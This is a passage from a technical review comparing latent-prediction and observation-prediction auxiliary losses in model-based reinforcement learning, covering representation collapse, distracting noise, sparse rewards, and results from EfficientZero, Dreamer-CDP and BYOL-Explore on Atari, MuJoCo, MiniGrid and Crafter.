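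The most recent addition is MeanQ-BBF, by Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. It trains five copies of BBF and averages their value estimates. They report the interquartile mean instead of the ordinary one:

| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Training cost relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
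| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

These figures come from five runs per game with two network updates per agent step. BBF does better with eight updates per step, but that was beyond Feigenbaum and colleagues' budget, so its score here is not its best. Each of the five copies in MeanQ-BBF has its own latent-prediction loss, to keep the copies as independent as possible. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not test MeanQ-BBF without that loss.

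## Noisy observations: predicting latents or predicting observations

A world model can also learn from the steps between rewards by predicting or reconstructing the observation, as DreamerV3 does. The encoder cannot make this target easier to predict, because it does not affect the pixels. If it gave every screen the same latent state, the decoder could only output the average screen, and the loss would stay high.

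The drawback of predicting observations is that the loss counts every pixel equally. Suppose a ball covers 4 pixels and moving leaves cover 1,000, and all the pixels vary by the same amount. A model that can track only one has an error of 1,000 units if it tracks the ball and 4 if it tracks the leaves. With latent prediction, the encoder can drop the leaves without increasing the loss, but it can also drop the ball.

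### Both losses in a linear model

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, compared the two losses in a linear model with a finite number of states and a fixed policy. The matrix $P$ holds the transition probabilities, and $\Phi$ holds $k$ features for each state. $F$ predicts the next features, $\Psi$ decodes them into an observation, and the weights $v$ turn features into a value. If all states are equally common, the losses are

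$$L_{\text{obs}}=\lVert\Phi F\Psi-P\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{latent}}=\lVert\Phi F-\operatorname{sg}(P\Phi)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{value}}=\lVert\Phi v-\operatorname{sg}(r+\gamma P\Phi v)\rVert^2$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

Latent prediction, when used alone, favours the leading eigenvectors of $P$, as in the earlier theory of the stop-gradient. Observation prediction favours the leading singular vectors, which earlier work had shown to be the best features when the reward is unknown. Voelcker and colleagues therefore expected observation prediction to work better than latent prediction when either is the only source of features.

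They model a distraction as a second process that runs beside the game, never affects it and earns no reward. The eigenvalues of the combined process are the products of the two processes' eigenvalues. Suppose the game has one informative feature, with eigenvalue 0.5, and the background has two, with 0.9 and 0.8:

| Feature | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| First background feature | 0.9 |
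| Second background feature | 0.8 |
| Game feature | 0.5 |
| Game feature times a background feature | 0.45 and 0.40 |

An encoder limited to three features keeps the constant and the two background features, so the best reward estimate it allows is the same in every game state. If transitions are symmetric, the eigenvectors and singular vectors coincide, so both losses fail this way. Noise drawn independently at each step does not cause this failure in this model, because its next value is unpredictable and all its eigenvalues except the constant's are therefore zero.

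Voelcker and colleagues then added the value loss to both the latent-prediction and observation-prediction losses. The latent loss has zero gradient at any set of eigenvectors, not only the leading ones. If the reward depends on at most $k$ eigenvectors, an encoder that represents them is a stationary point of both the latent loss and the value loss, with no value error. They state that observation prediction has no such point unless its leading singular vectors already cover the reward. They conclude that latent prediction is usually the better auxiliary loss, especially with distractions.

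This argument shows that a good stationary point exists, but not that it is stable or that training reaches it. The latent loss's theoretical advantage also disappears when transitions are symmetric. In the example above, the observation loss also has a zero gradient when the encoder holds the constant, the game feature and one background feature. That point is a saddle, which the proposition does not account for, but the latent loss on its own is unstable there too.

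Their third prediction is about how the environment displays its states. Making the background twice as bright gives it more weight in the observation loss. In the linear model, such changes do not affect the latent loss because the encoder can undo them.

### Tests on MinAtar

Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid, with 30 runs of each agent. They added each loss to DQN, an agent without a world model that estimates the return of each action:

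| Test | Expected from the theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss added to value learning | latent prediction better | latent prediction better in three of five games |
| Loss as the only source of features | observation prediction better | observation prediction clearly better |
| Observations scrambled by a random matrix | latent prediction suffers less | all agents much worse; latent prediction recovered more in two games |
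| Fresh random noise added | only mild harm | small advantage for latent prediction in some games |
| Two copies of another game added | latent prediction better | no clear winner; several agents learned nothing |

In the second test, latent prediction learned no useful features in several games. Neither loss made DQN worse when added to value learning on the original games.

The results on the game Seaquest went against the theory. Observation prediction did much better there as the only source of features than when combined with value learning, and on its own it did as well as latent prediction combined with value learning. Seaquest has the rarest rewards of the five games, so Voelcker and colleagues suggest that features based purely on what happens on screen may be more useful there.

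The added game was Freeway, played with random actions. This is the closest test of the kind of distraction the theory describes, an independent process with its own lasting patterns, and latent prediction had no clear advantage in it. As the theory predicted, lasting patterns were harder to cope with than fresh noise.

In a second set of tests, on 15 continuous-control tasks with ten runs each, latent prediction did better, even when it was the only source of features. When a simulated humanoid served as the distraction, agents learned something useful in only seven tasks. Latent prediction led in three of these and fell behind in one. The continuous-control tasks give frequent rewards, which may be why the results differ from those on MinAtar.

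### Up to 256 dimensions of noise

Ni and colleagues added 16 to 256 random numbers to the measurements that a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant receives in MuJoCo. The numbers were new at every step and had no effect on the best possible return. The researchers changed only the agent's auxiliary loss, with 12 runs of 1.5 million steps each.

As the noise increased, returns fell much faster with observation prediction than with latent prediction. The agent with neither loss, which learned from reward alone, did even worse than the one that predicted observations. This was surprising, since the reward-only agent did not have to predict the noise.

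All the methods degraded severely on the ant with 128 noise dimensions, and Ni and colleagues leave the cause open. The proportion of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because noise made up 54% of the ant's input (128 noise dimensions and 111 real measurements), compared with 94% of the walker's (256 noise dimensions and 17 real measurements).

Wasted capacity does not fully explain the damage to observation prediction either. The best prediction of a fresh random number is its average, which a decoder can output without using the latent state. The noise more likely did harm by making the gradients erratic.

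Reconstructing the present observation, by contrast, requires the latent state to carry the noise. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) compressed 20 noisy measurements of a small simulated system into four numbers. Removing the reconstruction loss improved the result considerably, and even random projections beat the model trained to reconstruct. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, separated signal from noise so well that its fifth through eighth components did even better than latent prediction, although it did not identify which components held the signal.

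### A coin flip

Random outcomes also affect the latent loss. Suppose an agent flips a coin, and the encoder represents heads as 1 and tails as −1. If the model predicts 1, its squared error is 0 for heads and 4 for tails, or 2 on average. If it predicts 0, the error is 1 either way. The best prediction is therefore 0, even though the encoder maps no observation to 0.

For a prediction $p$ and a random next latent state $z'$,

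$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p-z'\rVert^2=\lVert p-\mathbb{E}z'\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z'-\mathbb{E}z'\rVert^2$$

The left side is the practical loss, which an agent can compute from sampled outcomes. The first term on the right is the ideal objective, the distance from the average outcome, and the second is the variance of the outcomes. At $p=0$, the practical loss is 1, the ideal objective is 0 and the variance is 1. Ni and colleagues prove that the practical loss is never below the ideal objective and equals it in deterministic environments.

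They prove the same for losses that compare probability distributions. A model that gives each side of a fair coin a probability of one half is exactly right, but its KL divergence loss against a single observed outcome is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ instead of 0.

Estimating the ideal objective requires two independent outcomes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, of the same action in the same situation, but ordinary play supplies only one. With both outcomes, the product $(p-z_1)(p-z_2)$ equals the ideal objective on average. For a fair coin with outcomes ±1 and a prediction of $p=0$, the product is 1 when the two flips agree and −1 when they differ, so it averages 0.

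With a detached target, the variance term raises the loss and makes individual gradients noisier but doesn't change the average gradient. If the target were trainable, training could also reduce the variance by giving heads and tails similar latent states.

A planner can choose badly even when the model predicts the average state perfectly. Suppose the agent can either take a sure 0.7 points or flip the coin, see the face, and earn 1 point for naming it. Flipping is worth 1 point, but the predicted state after the flip is 0, which doesn't indicate the face. If the planner estimates the reward from that state by averaging over the two faces, it calculates 0.5 for either answer and takes the 0.7. EfficientZero also trains its value network on unrolled states, so the network could learn that state 0 is worth 1. A deeper search would still have to choose an answer without information about the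 face.

If the projections of the two outcomes are at right angles, the best prediction under EfficientZero's cosine loss points halfway between them and scores −0.71. If they point in opposite directions, every prediction scores 0 on average, so the loss doesn't favor any of them. Ni and colleagues also count image augmentation as a source of randomness, so EfficientZero's random shifts add randomness even when the game is deterministic.

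Predicting observations with squared error has the same problem, since the prediction that minimizes the expected error is a blurred picture of both faces. One remedy is a model that represents several possible outcomes. To do this, *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces the deterministic predictor of an image model with a stochastic one.

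### Which features latent prediction drops

It might seem that latent prediction always drops whatever it cannot predict. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, show that an unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict another. Their theory covers latent-prediction models in which a penalty fixes how much information the latent state holds. Among the sets of features that fit, the loss favours the set $S$ with the highest mutual information

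$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. The light's current colour doesn't help predict its next colour, and the cyclist's current movement doesn't help predict the next movement. Each feature alone therefore has 0 bits of mutual information between its current and next values. Together they have 1 bit, because the light determines what the cyclist does next. In simple image sequences, Levy and colleagues confirmed that an unpredictable feature became easier to decode from the latent state as it became more useful for predicting other features.

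The theory also explains some harmful omissions. Levy and colleagues cite a world model of Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another experiment they cite, a visual cue determined which action earned a reward, but the latent state hardly recorded it. The cue changed at random and predicted nothing else on screen. That model did not train on rewards, and a reward loss could have preserved the cue.

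Reconstruction does not guarantee that latent states keep information about important objects either. After training agents on DMLab, Bredis and colleagues froze the latent states and trained decoders on them. In the examples they show, task-relevant objects appeared and then faded with Dreamer, which learns by reconstruction, but remained visible with NE-Dreamer.

### Moving backgrounds

Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, gave three agents the same Dreamer architecture and changed only how they learned from observations. One reconstructed the image, one predicted latent states with a moving-average target, and one used a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick the true future image patch out of a batch. Li tested them on three control tasks, with three runs each:

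| Background | Reconstruction | Latent prediction | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | similar | similar | similar |
| Moving coloured balls | learned, but stayed much lower on one task | hardly improved on any task | matched or beat reconstruction on two tasks |
| Natural video | little progress | close to random play | best on all three tasks |

When the distractors were moving balls, latent prediction did worse than reconstruction, the reverse of the MuJoCo result. The type of noise may explain this. The random numbers in MuJoCo were new at every step, but a ball's path is easy to predict, so an encoder can lower its latent loss by representing the balls. Li suggests the same explanation.

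The comparison is imperfect because, as Li writes the losses, the contrastive model receives the actions between the present and the future observation, but the latent predictor does not. Without the actions, a predictor is more likely to encode things that the agent does not control. The experiment is also small, and Li reports scores but not the rank of the latent states.

Giving the model the action does not solve the problem by itself. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) added up to 30 moving distractor cells to a small grid world. The average distance between a model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while its prediction loss kept improving. The latent state still held the information about the action's effect, but the predictions hardly used it. Their remedy subtracts the average prediction over all actions, which removes anything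 that does not depend on the agent's action. It fails when the distractors move in response to the agent's actions.

LeWorldModel, which relies on a penalty against collapse, is vulnerable too. Its planning got much worse when *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, and *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that visual distractors made its latent space collapse. Neither result compares latent prediction with observation prediction.

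### Using both losses

An agent can also train on both. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, did so on 28 control tasks with plain backgrounds, with five runs each. The normalised scores set random play at 0 and DrQ-v2, an agent without a world model, at 1:

| Version | Mean score out of 1,000 | Normalised mean | Normalised interquartile mean |
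|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| Without observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| Without latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Both, but without adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

Latent prediction contributed more than observation prediction, but the differences in the ordinary mean are small. The normalised mean exaggerates them because DrQ-v2 scores only a few points on the humanoid tasks, where a gain of ten points multiplies the normalised score. Observation prediction added nothing to the interquartile mean.

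The adapters are two small layers that separate the latent loss from the features the agent uses to estimate values. When Liu and colleagues removed the adapters, the ordinary mean was lower than when they removed latent prediction. How an agent applies the loss can therefore matter as much as which loss it uses.

### When each loss is the better choice

Latent prediction is the better first choice when observations contain a lot of unpredictable noise and the agent also learns values from reasonably frequent rewards. The MuJoCo results support this most directly. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) adds theoretical support from outside reinforcement learning. It finds latent prediction preferable when irrelevant features are strong, and reconstruction preferable when they are weak and little is known about which image changes would help.

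Observation prediction is safer when no other loss shapes the encoder, as the MinAtar results show, although the continuous-control tasks were an exception. It is also worth trying when observations are clean and rewards are rare. It beat latent prediction on MiniGrid. On the survival game Crafter, agents without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer until *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched it.

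Neither latent prediction nor observation prediction is reliable when the background moves predictably. Both can fill the latent state with details unrelated to the reward, and increasing the loss's weight could make this worse. A contrastive loss or a loss that isolates the effects of actions is more promising in this case, but the evidence comes from small experiments. EfficientZero already trains on rewards and values, which favours latent prediction, but no one has tested replacing its consistency loss with observation prediction on noisy Atari screens.

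## What the loss does for agents with sparse rewards

When rewards are rare, it is hard for an agent to find one and hard to learn quickly from the few it finds. Suppose a reward comes only after ten correct actions in a row, with four choices each time. Random play succeeds in about one attempt in a million, and 100,000 steps allow only 10,000 attempts. A consistency loss trains on stored play, so it does nothing directly to improve these odds. It can help more after the first success, because an encoder that already distinguishes the ten positions has less left to learn from a single reward.

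### Why rare rewards raise the risk of collapse

The reward loss discourages collapse only if rewards vary. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives in a fraction $p$ of all steps, and the screen shows when it is due. With an informative encoder, the reward network can predict it exactly. With a constant latent state, the network can only give the reward a probability of $p$ at every step, which adds

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

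to the average cross-entropy loss:

| Steps with a reward | Extra loss if the latent state is constant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.693 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.325 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 |
| none | 0 |

Raising the cosine between prediction and target from 0.98 to 1 lowers EfficientZero's weighted consistency loss by 0.04 per step. If only one step in 1,000 brings a reward, an encoder can lower the sum of the consistency and reward losses by making every latent state the same, even though the model then can't predict which steps bring rewards. The stop-gradient may still keep training from reaching that solution, but the reward loss does little to prevent it.

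The value loss protects better against collapse once the agent has found a reward. With EfficientZero's discount factor, a reward 58 steps away still counts for half its value, so a single reward eventually produces different value targets across a long stretch of play. These targets take time to form because each includes at most five observed rewards and relies on the agent's own value estimate for the rest. If the encoder barely distinguishes the steps before a reward from other steps, that estimate hardly rises, and the targets further back stay flat.

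Before the agent receives its first reward, none of MuZero's three losses requires an informative latent state. The reward and value targets are zero everywhere. When all values are equal, the tree search visits actions roughly in proportion to their probabilities under the policy, so the policy target mostly repeats the policy. EfficientZero adds random noise at the root of the search, but no latent state could help predict that noise.

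Training on zero rewards can also erode features that the encoder already has. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, modelled an agent whose value estimate is a weighted sum of learned features. For a single feature of size $\phi$ with weight $w$, equal learning rates and no rewards, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-\kappa\,w^2\phi,\qquad\frac{dw}{dt}=-\kappa\,\phi^2w$$

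where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The correct value is zero, and training approaches it by shrinking both numbers. The difference $\phi^2-w^2$ never changes, so only the smaller of the two reaches zero. A feature that starts at 0.5 with a weight of 1 disappears. A feature that starts at 1 with a weight of 0.5 survives at 0.87, but its weight disappears, and the value loss then stops training the feature. Lyle and Rowland warn of this stalled training in sparse-reward environments.

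They also show that if the agent makes a very large number of value predictions, each with its own fixed random weights, its features move towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix even when every reward is zero. In the linear theory, latent prediction favours the same eigenvectors, so it could also help the agent learn features before it receives its first reward.

### Collapse in Montezuma's Revenge

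Experiments on Atari support the link between sparse rewards and collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) trained three agents that estimate the return of each action. They measured feature rank over 5,000 states by counting the singular values above a fixed threshold. Unlike effective rank, this count also falls when all the features shrink together.

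Rank fell consistently only in sparse-reward games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The fall was steepest in QR-DQN, which predicts the whole distribution of returns. Training another agent to also predict randomly generated signals raised its rank and its score in Montezuma's Revenge. In complex games with frequent rewards, this extra task could slow learning.

Lyle and colleagues also trained agents on a version of Pong with sparser rewards. In one unlucky run, the features collapsed, and the agent made progress only after the features recovered. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis that covers the same work, says more generally that agents in sparse-reward environments cannot improve their policy until they recover from collapse.

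To prevent collapse, Lyle and colleagues used a method called InFeR, which adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing a scaled-up version of their initial values. InFeR greatly improved Rainbow in Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN, a simpler agent that explores only by taking occasional random actions, had scored zero throughout training, but with InFeR it overtook ordinary Rainbow in the last 40 million frames. Poor features had therefore been part of the problem in a game known for difficult exploration.

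When Lyle and colleagues gave Rainbow the outputs of a separate random network, its scores hardly changed, so InFeR's benefit did not come from the random features themselves. InFeR slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids, though doubling the width of the network's last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that other groups have also found low rank in agents that perform poorly. High rank does not guarantee success, however. Lyle and colleagues' results show the danger of training on sparse rewards alone, but they did not test a latent-prediction loss. A consistency loss could reduce that danger by supplying other targets, or add to it by favoring constant latent states.

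### Pong, Freeway and Private Eye

Ye and colleagues argue that MuZero's lack of training signals is worse when rewards are sparse, and that the consistency loss makes up for it. Three of their own games show where this argument holds:

| | Pong | Freeway | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Human | 14.6 | 29.6 | 69,571.3 |
| MuZero | −6.7 | 21.8 | 56.3 |
| Full EfficientZero | 20.1 | 21.8 | 96.7 |
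| Without the consistency loss | −1.5 | 21.8 | 100.0 |
| Without the value prefix | 16.8 | 21.8 | 100.0 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 19.5 | 21.8 | 100.0 |

In Pong, where a game ends at 21 points, the loss turned a narrow average defeat into an almost perfect score. Whether this counts as a sparse-reward result depends on the definition. Ye and colleagues call Pong a sparse-reward game, while Lyle and colleagues use the ordinary version as their example of dense rewards. Most steps bring no reward, but every rally ends with a point for one side. Even a random player receives about twenty negative rewards per game, and the agent without the consistency loss won almost as many points as it lost. The gain in Pong is therefore evidence that the loss helps an agent learn from rewards it already gets.

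In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. All five agents scored exactly 21.8, which suggests that they settled on the same simple behaviour, perhaps walking straight ahead regardless of the traffic. CURL, an agent without a world model, scored 26.7 within the same budget, so better play was possible.

Private Eye requires a long search for clues and stolen goods. The three reduced versions of EfficientZero all scored exactly 100, so they probably collected one easy reward and then found nothing more. The full version did no better, while the human tester scored about 700 times as much.

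EfficientZero's exploration method could explain these two results. It relies on random variation in the agent's moves and gives no bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. Suppose the dynamics function correctly predicts that a door leads to a new room. The reward and value networks have never been trained on a reward from that room, so nothing in their training would lead them to predict a high value for it or lead the search to favor the door.

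Even small errors in the value network can mislead the search. MuZero rescales the values in its tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the values range from 0 to 0.0001, then 0.00001 and 0.00005 become 0.1 and 0.5, though the difference between them is meaningless. Ye and colleagues therefore divide by the range or by 0.01, whichever is larger, so the two values become 0.001 and 0.005. This keeps the search from treating small errors as real differences in value, but it doesn't help the agent find rewards.

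The scores don't show that exploration was the only obstacle. The consistency loss might have improved the world model in both games without affecting the score, but Ye and colleagues report no measurements of the model in either game. EfficientZero also clips large rewards during training, so it may not learn which rewards are worth the most points. For Freeway and Private Eye, Ye and colleagues published only one score for each reduced version, and the three games differ in much more than how often they give rewards.

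### Twenty tasks in MiniGrid

Ni and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent earns a reward only by completing the task. They trained agents in nine runs per task, each lasting about four million steps. Each observation has 147 numbers, and the agent has seven actions. A return closer to 1 means the agent finished faster.

Ni and colleagues added either latent prediction or observation prediction to R2D2, an agent that estimates the return of each action, and left the rest of the agent unchanged. They compared the interquartile mean of the returns over all tasks and runs. Latent prediction clearly beat R2D2 without an auxiliary loss, and observation prediction beat both.

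Ni and colleagues expected observation prediction to do well because MiniGrid's observations are small and noise-free and its transitions are deterministic. They recommend observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards. Collapse may be another reason for the result, since an encoder cannot make the observation itself easier to predict. Latent prediction preserved the rank of the latent states only with a moving-average target.

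They also trained versions in which the encoder learned only by predicting rewards and either the next latent state or the next observation, with no gradient from the return estimates. This change hurt performance much more with latent prediction than with observation prediction. The result fits the collapse argument, because when the reward is almost always zero and the return estimates provide no gradient, little keeps a latent-prediction encoder informative. An encoder trained by observation prediction still has to help predict what the agent will see.

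These results support using an auxiliary loss when rewards are sparse, but they don't establish which of the two losses is better in general. All 20 tasks have sparse rewards, so the experiment has no dense-reward version for comparison. It also doesn't include image observations like those in Atari, which are larger and take more computation to predict. An agent could use both losses, as Liu and colleagues did in continuous control, but they did not examine how the benefit depends on how often rewards occur.

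### Dreamer-CDP on Crafter

Latent prediction can do as well as reconstruction on at least one visual task with sparse rewards. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. It has 22 achievements, and the agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. The usual measure combines the success rates $s_i$, in per cent:

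$$\text{score}=\exp\Big(\frac1{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big)-1$$

Because of the logarithm, an agent gains most from unlocking something new. Raising a success rate from 0 to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising it from 90 to 100% adds only 0.10.

Hauri and Zenke started from DreamerV3, removed the loss that reconstructs the screen, and added latent prediction. DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, a memory that summarises the past and a random discrete code for the present. Dreamer-CDP first turns the screen $x_t$ into a vector $u_t$ of continuous numbers. A small network $q$ then predicts this vector from the memory $h_t$, which contains the earlier observations and actions but not the present screen:

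$$L_{\text{CDP}}=-\cos\big(\operatorname{sg}(u_t),\,q(h_t)\big)$$

The target depends only on the screen. If it also depended on the memory, the model could lower the loss by making its memory more predictable. Earlier Dreamer agents without reconstruction predicted the discrete code instead, and Hauri and Zenke suggest this choice may explain their poor results on Crafter.

The target is detached and uses no moving average. To prevent collapse, Hauri and Zenke follow the theory that the predictor should stay close to its optimum. They give the memory network and the predictor a learning rate of 0.0004, about 67 times the encoder's 0.000006. In the one-weight model of the stop-gradient, a faster predictor also preserved a feature that otherwise vanished.

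The results after a million steps are:

| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Without latent prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2% | – |
| Without gradients from the reward predictor | 12.7 ± 1.6% | – |
| Without the losses that align the discrete codes | 6.3 ± 1.9% | – |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5 ± 1.6% | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| MuDreamer, which predicts actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6% | 5.6 ± 1.6 |

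Dreamer-CDP's figures are means over seven runs, each followed by its standard deviation. Without latent prediction, the remaining losses, including reward prediction, could not train a useful world model. Latent prediction still worked fairly well when the reward predictor sent no gradient to the world model, so the encoder cannot have collapsed completely in that version. Hauri and Zenke don't report the rank of the latent states, so partial collapse remains possible.

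Latent prediction alone was not enough. The score also fell sharply without the losses that make the predicted discrete codes match the encoded ones, which is unsurprising because Dreamer trains its policy on sequences of predicted codes.

The scores of Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 differ by less than the standard deviation of Dreamer-CDP's runs, and DreamerV3 earned more reward. Total reward mostly counts how many achievements the agent unlocks per episode, while the score favours variety across episodes, so the two measures can rank agents differently. Hauri and Zenke took DreamerV3's figures from earlier papers instead of running it again. They also changed the amount of training per step in their own agent, which makes the comparison less exact.

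Crafter's rewards are moderately sparse. An agent that earns about ten points per episode easily finds its first reward, but the later achievements require long sequences of actions. A better Dreamer result, 19.4%, came from changing which stored experiences the agent trained on, so changing the auxiliary loss is not the only way to improve learning in Crafter.

### Turning prediction error into a reward

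Latent prediction error can also help an agent find rewards by guiding where it explores. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor et al., 2022) adds this error to the reward as a bonus, so the agent visits places that the model predicts badly and the model learns from the new data. As the predictions improve, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on to other places.

BYOL-Explore has an LSTM-like network that summarises the history and a second one that predicts future latent states from the coming actions. Its target is a moving average with a decay rate of 0.99. For each new observation, the agent adds up the errors of all the predictions that it made of that observation from earlier moments. It divides this sum $\ell$ by a running standard deviation $\sigma$ and keeps only the part above a running mean $\mu$:

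$$\text{bonus}=\max\Big(\frac{\ell}{\sigma}-\mu,\,0\Big)$$

Suppose three earlier predictions had cosines of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 with the target. The squared distances between the scaled vectors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7. If $\sigma=0.2$ and $\mu=2$, the bonus is 1.5. In Atari, Guo and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.1 before adding it to the game's reward, so it adds 0.15.

BYOL-Explore was tested on the ten Atari games that earlier work had judged hardest to explore, with three runs each. It came close to human scores or exceeded them, and scored well above both the same agent without a bonus and two older curiosity methods. A version that predicted one step ahead and trained on longer sequences beat the human score in all ten games. These figures use each agent's best score during training, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

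Guo and colleagues trained a version in which the world model and the acting agent shared no networks, so latent prediction could affect the agent's behaviour only through the exploration bonus, not through better features. This version still beat the agent without a bonus and both older methods. When they instead froze the target network at its random initial weights, the results were much worse. The bonus therefore depends on learned latent states. Complete collapse would remove it, because every prediction would be correct and no place would seem new.

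In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore visited more than 20 rooms on average when the bonus was its only reward. The best published result for random network distillation, an older curiosity method, was 17 rooms.

The method also worked in DM-HARD-8, a set of eight three-dimensional tasks in which the agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple. A single agent trained on all eight tasks did well on five and beat the human score on four, while the two older methods never earned a reward on most of the tasks. With frozen random targets, the agent solved a task that mainly required moving around but failed at tasks that required using objects. Predicting only one step ahead slowed learning and lowered the final scores in DM-HARD-8. In Atari, the same change slightly raised the average of scores capped at the human level but lowered the median uncapped score by about 40%.

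Five of the ten hard Atari games also belong to Atari 100k. EfficientZero's consistency loss, which adds no bonus, had mixed effects on them:

| Game | With the loss | Without it | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 808.5 | 961.3 | 7,127.7 |
| Freeway | 21.8 | 21.8 | 29.6 |
| Hero | 9,315.9 | 5,824.4 | 30,826.4 |
| Private Eye | 96.7 | 100.0 | 69,571.3 |
| Qbert | 13,781.9 | 5,340.7 | 13,455.0 |

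The large gain in Qbert does not show that the loss solves exploration, because Ye and colleagues describe the game's rewards as dense. However, a game with frequent small rewards can still require exploration for a high score. BYOL-Explore's success in all five games also does not show what a bonus would do for EfficientZero, because the BYOL-Explore agent uses no tree search and was not limited to two hours of play.

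Unlike an ordinary consistency loss, a prediction bonus can keep drawing the agent to truly random outcomes. The model can never learn to predict a coin flip, for example, so the bonus may not fade and the agent may keep flipping the coin. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusions to fairly deterministic environments. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) presents a successor, BYOL-Hindsight, for environments with random outcomes.

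### Isolating the frequency of rewards

A direct test would change only how often the agent receives rewards. In Pong, for example, researchers could award the points after every rally, after every five rallies or only at the end of the game. They could then train EfficientZero on each version with and without the consistency loss, and record the score and the rank of the representation. Lyle and colleagues ran a similar test with a sparser version of Pong, but without latent prediction.

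Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) give indirect evidence in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, where they added an auxiliary loss based on the next state to an agent that learns simulated movement and object handling. They argue that auxiliary losses can stabilise features when rewards are sparse, because value learning alone may then fail to produce useful ones. The loss had a small effect overall and a larger one when each update used fewer samples. Their environments differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the results don't show how the benefit depends on how often rewards occur.

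*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses small tasks in which an agent must track a hidden state, such as a count modulo 3 or 5, and learns from a sparse reward for the outcome. An auxiliary loss trains the agent to predict the next symbol it will observe, not a latent state. On the easier tasks, this loss did not help and could lower the reward, because the agent already learned the hidden state from the outcome alone.

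In the harder modulo-5 task, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step that carried some information about the hidden state. Most of the improvement came from this symbol. With it, the agent reached a reward of 0.90 without the prediction loss and 0.93 with the loss, over five runs. The loss helped more on test cases unlike those in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The experiment varied the difficulty of the task and the information in the observations, but the reward was sparse throughout.
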